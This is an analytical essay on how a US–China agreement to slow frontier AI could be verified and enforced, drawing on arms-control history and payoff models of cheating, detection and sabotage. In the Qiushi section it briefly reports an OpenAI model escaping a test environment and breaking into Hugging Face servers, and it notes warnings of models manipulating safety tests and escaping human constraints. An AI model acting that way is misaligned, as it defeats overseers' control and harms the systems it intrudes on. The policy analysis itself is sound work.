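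The project would also be slow. In the scenario, about half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development, 200 times what the secret project has. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the secret project would work at about 7 percent of the open projects' speed (1/√200). It would need 14 years to make the progress they could make in one. This is a simplification, but Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project also concluded that a hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage.

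To succeed, a secret project must make fast enough progress while staying hidden. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of this at less than 10 percent in its scenario. For example, if a project has a 30 percent chance of being fast enough and, if it is, a 30 percent chance of avoiding discovery until it finishes, its chance of success is 9 percent. The estimate of around 20 percent by one of the plan's authors also includes secret projects that come close enough to force the members to act.

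Past smuggling is a useful check on the size of the hidden share. An estimated 3 percent of world compute had been smuggled by 2025, more than twice the top of the plan's range. But those 660,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.33 percent of the world's stock if it grows to 200 million by 2029. If smuggling keeps pace with the market, a secret project would have 3 percent of the 2029 stock, or 6 million H100-equivalents. By Gan's rule, it could then work at about a quarter of full speed, taking four years to match one year of open progress. A secret project's low chance of success therefore depends on the United States reducing smuggling before a deal begins.

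A reader of the project's blog raised a different objection, that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, so Beijing would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed. That could make an attempt more likely without improving its chance of success. The agreement itself would cause the slowdown, so China would also get it by complying, without the expense of a secret project or the risk of exposure.

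### How better algorithms help a secret project

The largest training runs have become easier to spot. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for the past decade. But the compute needed to match an existing model falls as training methods improve, so violations of an agreement that holds capabilities at a fixed level could become harder to detect.

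If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, then after a little under eight years the secret project in Plan A could do with its own chips what would have taken all the open projects' research compute at the start. This could put it ahead during a pause, when its rivals stay where they are, but not in a race, where they could use the same methods. A site that needed 10,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning would need fewer than 1,000 within four years, too few to recognize by satellite. The response window would also shrink.

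Plan A makes this problem worse in one respect by requiring developers to publish all their AI research. Openness helps each country check the other, but it also gives secret projects every new method. In the scenario, researchers discover how to make a model keep learning while people use it, which *AI 2040* calls "a huge gift" to any secret project. The AI Futures Project would try to limit the damage by steering developers toward progress that is hard to copy, such as methods that work only at very large scale or depend on huge collections of training exercises. Its preference for more compute over better algorithms serves the same purpose.

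Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that finding hidden chips will eventually become impossible. More efficient hardware brings that point closer by fitting the same compute into a smaller building, and so would better ways of training across distant sites. Tracking and monitoring individual chips still works when a dangerous model requires fewer of them, but it costs more because more people could break the rules. Alexander accepts that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, no agreement between rivals who distrust each other could work. Plan A is meant to be complete before then, within a decade or two.

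### Limits on research

The obvious remedy is to restrict research into better algorithms, but this is harder to verify than a cap on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports a study of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had created around half of those methods with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents of compute. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and supports a halt to the most advanced AI, knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

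Small experiments are not always enough, though, because many ideas that work on a few chips fail in larger models, and the benefit of some of the most important advances depends on scale. A secret team would have to test its ideas on more chips or accept more mistakes. It might also want to use a declared data center for the final training run, because declared data centers would have most of the compute. Scher therefore recommends that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. These reviews would not stop a government from using a new method in a secret data center.

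Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide might be able to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to monitor most of them. If the work became a crime, Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10 percent of its earlier level. But criminal law would do little to deter a project that the government itself ordered, which is the case that worries critics most.

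Rewards and protection for whistleblowers would help more against a state project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone inside a secret Chinese project, asylum that included their family might matter more than money. Inspectors could also demand to visit a suspicious site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members that right, but none has ever used it.

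As AI systems take over more of the research, counting experts becomes less useful. A government could run thousands of copies of a capable model in a hidden data center, with few human researchers who might defect or arouse suspicion. Monitoring AI systems closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors could monitor only the systems they knew about. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the most difficult challenge for limits on research too. If an agreement came into force before AI could do most of this work, a secret project would still need skilled people as well as chips.

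Scher's list of 28 possible measures includes several that would worry people in a free society, such as software that records researchers' work, reviews before publication and lie detectors. A government could use them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify a research ban, and does not claim that the 28 measures together would be enough.

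### Which methods exist now

Governments already have most of the tools for finding large hidden sites. The methods that would let declared data centers keep working under close supervision are less mature.

| Method | Purpose | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Finding sites above about 10 MW | In use |
| Informants, interviews and spying | Finding secret projects and research | Available now |
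| Inspectors, cameras and cutting power | Controlling declared sites | Available, but disruptive |
| Factory and sales records | Tracking new chips | Records exist, but no joint register |
| Chip location checks | Detecting movement between countries | Nvidia tool announced, accuracy limited |
| Monitoring and rerunning jobs | Allowing permitted work at declared sites | Needs development |
| Automated review of research code | Enforcing limits on research | Similar tools exist for finding software bugs |
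| Any method for sites of about 100 H100-equivalents | Finding very small hidden sites | No reliable method known |

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment for Plan A to take one or two years to prepare. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the hardware at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new data center. These sums are small compared with what companies spend on AI, but they don't account for the harm of exposing secrets to inspectors.

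Perrigo (2026) reported in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* that the group of engineers developing this equipment is still small. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to form a consortium that would test the technology and build one fully verifiable data center. Even if an American test succeeded, Chinese engineers would still need to examine the equipment themselves to confirm that it contained no hidden means of spying.

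Without these tools, an agreement could still take effect, but it would cost much more. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (December 1, 2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded that a pause on training at that time would probably require governments to shut down data centers and rely on inspectors and satellites. The new tools would let governments turn the data centers back on, but they would do little to help find a hidden site. That would still depend on intelligence work and on how many chips had gone missing before the agreement began.

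## What follows a detected violation

Finding a secret data center would not stop the project inside it. Fred Iklé, a RAND Corporation strategist who later led the US arms control agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", a 1961 article on a nuclear test ban. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. Even excellent inspections will not deter a government that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

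### Why governments hesitate

Iklé thought that evidence of a violation had to strike the public as authoritative and impartial. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, describes how often American evidence failed to meet that standard. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, but it persuaded so few people that many friendly governments stopped trusting American evidence. Roberts adds that other countries may find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishing the violator. An accusation about AI might rest on a satellite photograph of cooling equipment or the word of one informant, either of which would be easy to dispute.

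Leaders may also decide not to act on good evidence. Iklé expected the injured country to protect long-term policies that seemed more important than a violation it could no longer prevent. NIPP (2026), published by the institute where Dodge works, says Washington is usually "loath to call out" violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator, made a similar complaint about the response to Soviet violations. The long delays over the Krasnoyarsk radar and the 9M729 missile fit this account.

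*The Closing Window* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the agreement. This is plausible for leaders who signed out of fear, but less so for their successors or for leaders who signed to get a trade deal. Fear could also make a leader reluctant to restart a dangerous race.

### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheat

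Iklé distinguished restorative responses from punitive ones. A restorative response puts the injured country where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. A punitive response leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because the cheater can expect to gain if it goes undetected and to break even if it is caught.

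Suppose successful cheating is worth 8 to a government and inspectors would catch 80 percent of attempts. If getting caught carries no penalty, the government can expect to gain 1.6 by trying (20 percent of 8). A penalty of at least 2 would remove that gain (80 percent of 2 is 1.6).

Resuming AI development could itself punish the cheater, as it does in Gan's model, but only if the cheater sees a race as harmful and believes the threat to start one. Iklé wrote that the injured country must be ready for a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of more intense competition.

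The response must also fit within the window Gan describes. A government that has to assemble staff, chips and political support after it finds a violation could use up most of that time.

### Suspension, sanctions and automatic penalties

A country can respond to a violation without abandoning the whole agreement. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped sharing some of the data the treaty required and barred Russian inspectors, but both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads. The American measures did not persuade Russia to resume participation. Under an AI agreement, a country that discovered a forbidden training run could allow its own companies a run of the same size. This would keep the cheater from retaining its advantage and leave the other limits in place, though the two sides could disagree about how large the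 secret run had been.

Sanctions take longer to work. Iklé expected them to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited them with helping to bring North Korea to a nuclear deal in 1994, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Roberts found few cases in which outsiders had restored compliance without regime change in the violating country.

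The Iran nuclear deal came close to making sanctions automatic. Any participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. But a participant first had to decide to start this "snapback" procedure. Britain, France and Germany did so in August 2025, six years after Iran began exceeding the deal's limits. The sanctions returned a month later, and Russia and China refused to recognize them.

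An AI agreement could lift the training cap for both countries if either kept inspectors out for, say, 30 days. No leader would need to make a politically difficult accusation. But the rule could end the agreement over a misunderstanding, so the agreement would need a short procedure for settling disputes about access.

### The safeguards of 1963

A government can prepare its response to a violation in advance, as the United States did with the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried that the United States would lose its ability to test while the Soviet Union prepared another surprise, as it had in 1961, so they asked for four safeguards. President Kennedy accepted them, which helped the treaty pass the Senate by 80 votes to 19.

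| Safeguard of 1963 | Possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|
| An active program of underground tests, which remained legal | Smaller training runs, safety research and wide use of existing models |
| Modern laboratories able to attract and keep scientists | Funding to keep the engineers who build and run large training clusters |
| Facilities ready for a prompt return to atmospheric tests | Chips, power and saved code ready for a large training run |
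| Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity | Better intelligence on hidden chips and data centers |

Kennedy had worried that top scientists would not stay without real work to do, and the underground tests gave them that work. The government also kept Johnston Atoll in the Pacific available for atmospheric tests until Congress ended the funding in 1993. A democracy therefore paid for thirty years to stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, although nobody found out how quickly it could have done so.

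AI companies would have an advantage over the weapons laboratories, because running existing models uses many of the same chips and skills as training new ones. A government could require companies to be ready to start a large training run within 60 days and to rehearse the preparations every year, with foreign inspectors present so that the rehearsals did not look like violations. A delay as long as the one before the American atmospheric tests of 1962 would use up two-thirds of the 12-month response window in Gan's main example.

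Staying ready to respond to a violation can limit what an agreement achieves. After the 1963 test ban treaty, the United States tested nuclear weapons only underground but conducted more tests than it had before, so the arms race continued. If an AI agreement permitted enough research to keep every team fully prepared, it might slow AI development very little.

### Small steps instead of trust

Governments that distrust each other can also limit what they risk at any one time. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to reciprocate. Throughout the process, it keeps enough weapons to retaliate. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the first side answers firmly and then offers to try again.

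Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries refrained. The two superpowers and Britain signed the test ban eight weeks later. McGuire credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of the previous October with frightening both sides into cooperation. Both explanations may be right, since the crisis could have given the leaders a reason to try small steps.

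The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested reciprocity around 1980 in computer tournaments where programs played the prisoners' dilemma against each other many times. The winner was "tit for tat", a program by Anatol Rapoport that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It beat 13 other entries, then won again in a field of 62 programs whose authors knew the first result. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it got so many opponents to cooperate.

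Suppose each round had the payoffs in Gan's table. Against tit for tat, a player who cheats once and then makes peace gains 0.7 in the first round (3.2 − 2.5) but loses 1.9 in the next (2.5 − 0.6), when the other player retaliates. Cheating therefore leaves the player worse off on average if there is at least a 37 percent chance of a next round (0.7/1.9). In the contest over AI, however, a successful breakout could mean there is no next round.

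The programs also had accurate information about every move, which governments lack. If one of two tit-for-tat players mistakes cooperation for cheating, the two can keep retaliating in turn. Later research found that programs that sometimes leave apparent cheating unpunished do better when such mistakes occur, but this leniency is risky if a single violation could be decisive.

Dividing an agreement into smaller steps reduces the temptation to cheat at each one. Suppose full compliance is worth 10 to each side, while betraying the whole agreement at once is worth 12. If the parties divide it into ten equal steps, a side that cheats at the first step gains an extra 0.2 but risks the remaining 9. But some AI capabilities may not divide so neatly, because one forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model.

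### The parallel nuclear cuts of 1991

The largest real trial of reciprocal restraint began on September 27, 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American short-range nuclear weapons and asked Moscow to respond. A failed coup in Moscow the month before had raised fears about who would control Soviet nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days after Bush, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. American officials had prepared Bush's announcement in about three weeks, whereas the START treaty on long-range weapons had taken nine years to negotiate.

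| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, later Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range warheads on land | Promised to destroy all, and finished in 2003 | Promised to destroy all, and said in 2000 that it had nearly finished, which Washington later disputed |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Removed them from ships and attack submarines by mid-1992, but stored some | Said it had removed all of them and destroyed a third |

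The pledges were not legally binding and included no inspections. Estimates of the Soviet stock of short-range weapons in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 to almost 22,000, so outsiders could not work out how many Russia had destroyed. Russia now has an estimated 1,000 to 2,000 of these weapons, several times as many as the United States.

To a critic of arms control, this looks like asymmetric compliance, since the United States carried out its main promises while Russia probably kept some weapons it had promised to destroy. But both countries removed thousands of weapons from ships and forward bases at a dangerous moment. The remaining gap did not give Russia a decisive advantage, because the United States still had its long-range nuclear forces, consistent with Osgood's advice to keep the means of retaliation.

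The United States and China could begin with similarly limited steps on AI. Each could declare its largest data centers, then admit inspectors to one, and accept a cap on training only after the inspections had worked. If each step took six months, reaching the cap would take more than a year. As with any treaty that requires little, compliance with the early steps would be weak evidence that either country would comply with the later ones.

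### Threatening China into a deal

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to win a deal that slows both countries. The threat could also help enforce the deal, because Washington could hold back while China complied and carry out the threat if it caught China cheating.

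Throttling would be a weaker threat because it would also hurt the United States, and Beijing knows it. In September 2026, the two governments extended their trade truce by two months and agreed to tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026). The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) argues that fear of trade disruption is already changing American chip controls. A government that recently eased restrictions to protect trade would find it harder to convince China that it would impose severe ones later.

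McGuire would apply pressure before seeking an agreement. He rejects easing chip controls in the hope of goodwill, or waiting for an AI disaster to change Beijing's mind. He estimates that closing the gaps in export controls could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months, because the chips Chinese firms make in 2026 will supply only about 2 percent as much computing power as those American firms make. Beijing would then have reason to seek an agreement that limited American AI, and to fear the consequences of breaking it.

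A wider US lead would make an agreement easier to police. If the lead lengthened the response window from 12 months to 18, Gan's condition for deterrence would require a third less monitoring. But the United States would have less reason to limit itself as its lead grew, and China might doubt that it ever would. McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the AI talks. If the controls were already as tight as possible and compliance did not loosen them, China would have little to lose by cheating.

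China has already objected to combining restraint with pressure. Its foreign ministry called the AI slowdown appeal by Anthropic's chief executive fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The United States may not apply maximum pressure anyway. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group expects American policy to follow a middle path between making deals with China and strictly enforcing chip controls.

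### Shared warning signs

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree on when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. Warning signs could include AI doing more AI research on its own, models getting better at manipulating safety tests, or a sudden rise in chip use. When those signs showed that danger was growing faster than safeguards, specified kinds of development would slow or stop. Each country would give up less than under a permanent cap, and inspections would only need to make cheating risky and disadvantageous enough that complying was the better choice.

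Many of these signs would appear first inside AI companies, where a rival government cannot see them. A company that noticed one would have a reason to keep quiet, and the two governments could disagree about whether it was serious enough to require a pause. Each government would also need a way to slow or stop AI development at home. The US government can already act quickly, as it showed in June 2026 when it took two leading American models offline for 18 days. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government needs options between inaction and a shutdown.

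Wagman previously chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering. Its members review one another's rules, and banks treat countries on its lists of poor performers as riskier customers. SCSP, an American think tank, has proposed a similar system for AI, in which members that broke the rules would face consequences in the market. But the task force has less power over large countries. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not add Russia to its blacklist.

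### Penalties in a draft AI treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a full treaty text. A country suspected of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation failed, an executive council could order more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence could attack or sabotage the project.

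The council would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and both would have to agree before it acted. Each could therefore block a finding against itself or an inspection of a suspected site on its territory. The penalties would work against smaller countries but not against either of these two powers, which is the case that worries critics most. Each power would keep its own intelligence services and could still act alone, but short of an attack it could do little more than request an explanation and impose its own sanctions.

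The draft also omits the threat that supports Gan's agreement, which is a return to AI development. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction no matter who builds it, so restarting would endanger the injured country too. A member that wanted to leave lawfully would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips. General treaty law might let an injured country suspend its obligations sooner. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might one day weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement.

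The drafters could borrow the voting rule from the Iran deal, so that inspections of a suspected site would go ahead unless both powers voted to stop them. Neither could then veto an inspection of its own sites. Each could harass the other with false accusations, but the draft already limits these inspections to 20 a year in any one country.

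## How shared danger changes the gain from cheating

A government that shared Scher and colleagues' fear of superintelligence would have little reason to cheat, since success could be fatal to it too, but this danger won't deter leaders who don't believe in it. A country also gains less from cheating if each side can wreck the other's AI before it becomes decisive. The threat of sabotage deters cheating only if the other side can find the secret project and reach it.

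### When cheating stops paying

In Gan's model, successful cheating is worth 3.2 and mutual restraint 2.5. The 3.2 assumes a 20 percent chance that a country advancing alone causes a catastrophe. If that chance is *p*, Gan's formula makes a breakout worth 5(1 − p) − 0.8. Cheating and complying are equally attractive when:

5(1 − p) − 0.8 = 2.5

The solution is p = 0.34. If the risk is above 34 percent, a government that expects its rival to comply does better by complying too, even with no inspectors.

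Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, after a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, so each stays if the others seem likely to stay, but a hunter who expects the others to leave should leave too.

The table applies Gan's formulas to different levels of risk. In the rows below the baseline, one secret project is assumed to be as dangerous as an open race. The payoff from mutual restraint is 2.5 in every row. A government does better by pausing only if its confidence that its rival will pause exceeds the figure in the last column.

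| Chance of catastrophe (one advances / both advance) | Cheating while the rival pauses | Racing | Pausing while the rival advances | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 40% (Gan's baseline) | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | No level is enough |
| 40% / 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 50% / 50% | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 60% / 60% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 13% |
| 80% / 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | None |

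At a 40 percent risk, a government that pauses gains 0.3 if its rival pauses too (2.5 − 2.2) but loses 0.6 if the rival advances (1.0 − 0.4). It should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least twice as likely to pause as to advance. Dodge and Hochberg, who are sure that Beijing intends to cheat, would still race at that risk. Inspections would still be useful in a stag hunt, but mainly to reassure each government that the other was complying.

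Smaller risks of catastrophe also reduce the gain from cheating. If a lone project carried a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and a race still carried 40 percent, cheating would be worth 2.7, and deterring it would take only about a third as much monitoring as in Gan's baseline.

The 34 percent threshold depends on how much a government wants to dominate. Gan values sole control at 4 and survival at 1. If control were worth 9, a government would gain from cheating until the risk reached about 45 percent, and if it were worth 2, only until 20 percent. So a government that mainly wants to survive is much easier to deter than one that wants to dominate.

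### The risk that leaders believe in

Leaders act on the risk they perceive. Suppose a secret project has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but the leaders who order it think the chance is 20 percent. They expect a payoff of 3.2, when the expected payoff at the true risk is 1.7, so they go ahead and endanger everyone.

Governments may easily make this mistake about their own projects. They trust their own engineers and can blame a rival's accidents on the rival's political system. In July 2026, Zhong Yan wrote on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, about an OpenAI model that had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Zhong treated loss of control as a real risk but blamed the accident on America's market-led approach and weak attention to safety. A reader could conclude that the same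 technology would be safer in Chinese hands.

A secret project would probably be more dangerous than an open one, because it would have fewer outside experts to find mistakes and more reason to hurry. Its leaders may not know how far behind they are. Gan assumes that the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

The danger also shrinks as safety research succeeds. In the scenario that Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a single full-speed project has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A year's pause with continued safety research would cut that to 40 percent, and a second year at the same rate would cut it to about 17 percent. That is well below 34 percent, so cheating would again benefit a cheater who could use the research. The response window would also have shrunk by then, so an agreement that relied on fear early on would need better monitoring later.

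### What the two governments have said

Chinese official outlets have described the danger more bluntly than the American government has. Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi* on November 16, 2026, that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival during an intelligence explosion, in which it rapidly improves itself. Qing added that no country could cope with such risks alone. The journal's website repeated the warning on November 27.

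jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Qing did not call for slower development, and proposed starting cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and disease monitoring. The essay also blamed unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the great powers.

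Other Chinese statements are mixed on whether to slow AI development. A commentary in China Daily, a state newspaper, argued that it was better to "slow down a bit" for safety. It also argued that the countries with the most advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence, which would put most of the burden on the United States. But in May, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese government research academy, wrote in *Qiushi* that faster AI development was a strategic question for the country.

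Xi's public position is milder than the one in the November essay. In Shenzhen, he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about.

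Trump's statements have been less consistent. Before the September summit, he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He said China felt the same way, though Xi was asking for safeguards. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews reported. The next day, he said the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" and that superintelligence "may be too super".

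None of this shows that either government thinks the risk is above 34 percent, and neither has published an estimate. Zhong's article quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of AI escaping control completely at 10 to 20 percent. In Gan's model, a government that accepted those figures as the risk of its own project would still value a successful breakout at between 3.2 and 3.7, well above the 2.5 it would get from complying.

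China's appeals for restraint are also weak evidence of fear, because warnings are easy to issue and China would gain from slowing the leader. Limits on its own laboratories would be stronger evidence, but Chinese developers talk openly of having AI improve itself. jacquesthibs reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese AI companies increasingly expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. Leaders who share that expectation would have less reason to fear a secret project, since the most serious warnings are about systems far beyond human ability.

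### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotage could deter a government that does not fear AI itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the condition in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being attacked first. The reasoning has four steps:

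1. One country starts a project that could give it overwhelming power.
2. Its rivals feel threatened whatever happens, because success would let that country dominate them and loss of control would endanger everyone.
3. They sabotage the project. They can start by secretly degrading its training runs, then attack its power or cooling by computer, and finally bomb the data centers.
4. Because every government expects this, none tries to break out.

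Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought that this situation already largely existed, because data centers are easy to damage and hard to defend. They wanted governments to make it more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centers far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what the data centers do.

MAIM does not require an agreement, but it could help enforce one. A country whose rival cheats could threaten to join the race, but that threat is not believable when the risk of catastrophe is too high. Sabotage gives the country another way to respond.

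Sabotage may also punish the cheater less than a race would. If it ended the secret project and restored the agreement, the cheater would lose only the 0.8 it had spent on development and end up with 1.7, instead of the 1.0 from a race. To deter cheating, inspectors would then need a 47 percent chance of finding the project in time, instead of 32 percent. With a 12-month window, that takes about 0.052 findings a month, just below the 0.056 that both countries would pay for. This assumes that the sabotage works every time and doesn't start a war.

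### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's agreement would deliberately leave each country's computing power open to attack by the other. Once almost all their chips were in data centers open to inspection, either country could destroy the other's computing power, knowing it would lose its own in return. The sites in Mongolia and Canada would put each country's new chips close to the other's border. The plan's supporters call this mutually assured compute destruction.

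Suppose China expelled the inspectors and began an open race on its declared chips. The United States could destroy those chips, and China could respond by destroying American ones. Neither would then have the computing power to break out, so neither should have a reason to start. In the scenario, a growing share of both economies runs on AI, so losing the chips would do more damage every year.

The arrangement works better against an open breakout than against a covert violation. Destroying the declared data centers would leave any undiscovered chips intact. The AI Futures Project expects a secret project to be slow because the open projects have far more computing power, but after mutual destruction a hidden cluster might be the largest one left. Both countries would therefore still need to search for hidden chips, and a country that suspected its rival of having many would hesitate to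 carry out the threat.

### Unclear triggers

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a review of the plan, objects that nobody would know exactly when to attack. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, and both sides know this. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a new method is dangerous. The review argues that if the weapon's proper use were so hard to define, leaders would reasonably expect it to be used for other purposes.

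Plan A also has no fixed procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents yell, bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. The reviewer compares this unfavorably with the World Trade Organization, whose procedures are supposed to let countries settle disputes without relying on their relative power.

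One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system, but that even a loose arrangement, with open research and mutual vulnerability, would be better than nothing. This is a fair defense of the plan as a starting point, but it does not solve the problem of triggers. The two governments could reduce that problem by tying the threat to events both can observe, such as expelling inspectors or refusing access to a suspected site, and leaving arguments about dangerous research to regulators.

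### Hidden sites and escalation

A saboteur has to know where the target is. Satellites can miss small data centers, and a government could put larger ones underground or divide the work among several sites. Both measures would cost money and slow the project, which is useful even without sabotage. An agreement could also ban hardened data centers, so that building one would be a violation before any forbidden training began.

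The attacks on Iran in 2025 hit known targets but ended most inspections and left the country's enriched uranium unaccounted for. After an attack on a declared data center, inspectors might similarly lose track of the surviving chips and of the engineers who knew how to use them.

Attacking China or the United States would be far more dangerous than attacking Iran, because both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would begin with covert sabotage for this reason. But covert sabotage may fail, and a country whose training run keeps breaking down may suspect an attack when the cause is a software bug. Putting the data centers in Mongolia and Canada would spare Chinese and American territory but would draw two other countries into any conflict.

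Better communication would help, because a hotline can clear up a misunderstanding about an accident, though it cannot make a real attack acceptable. At their September summit, the United States and China agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

### Unequal dependence and other uses of the threat

The threat of destroying both countries' AI chips deters both only if both would lose by it. The reviewer of Plan A imagines that the American economy comes to depend on AI chips more than the Chinese economy does. China could then gain by joining the deal and provoking the destruction of everyone's chips. China already leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots and many other goods that its factories could presumably keep making without those chips. The United States could threaten other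 penalties, such as trade sanctions, to even out the losses, but an American president might prefer not to accept the vulnerability.

The same manufacturing strength could make China see less need for a deal. The reviewer doubts that an American lead of about eight months in AI would persuade Beijing to accept such an intrusive agreement. The plan's author conceded that the argument for China's cooperation would be much weaker if China caught up or did not realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Governments will accept the threat of compute destruction only if they think the alternative is worse, so the threat also depends on what they believe about AI.

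Either country could also threaten to destroy the other's computer chips in an unrelated dispute, for example over Taiwan, which Xi raised with Trump at Shenzhen. Nuclear weapons carry the same danger, but a nuclear threat over a minor issue is hard to believe because carrying it out could kill millions. Destroying chips might kill nobody, so leaders could be more willing to do it, and the reviewer suggests Beijing would worry about an unstable American president. The expected retaliation offers some protection, because a president who destroyed Chinese chips over Taiwan would lose American chips too.
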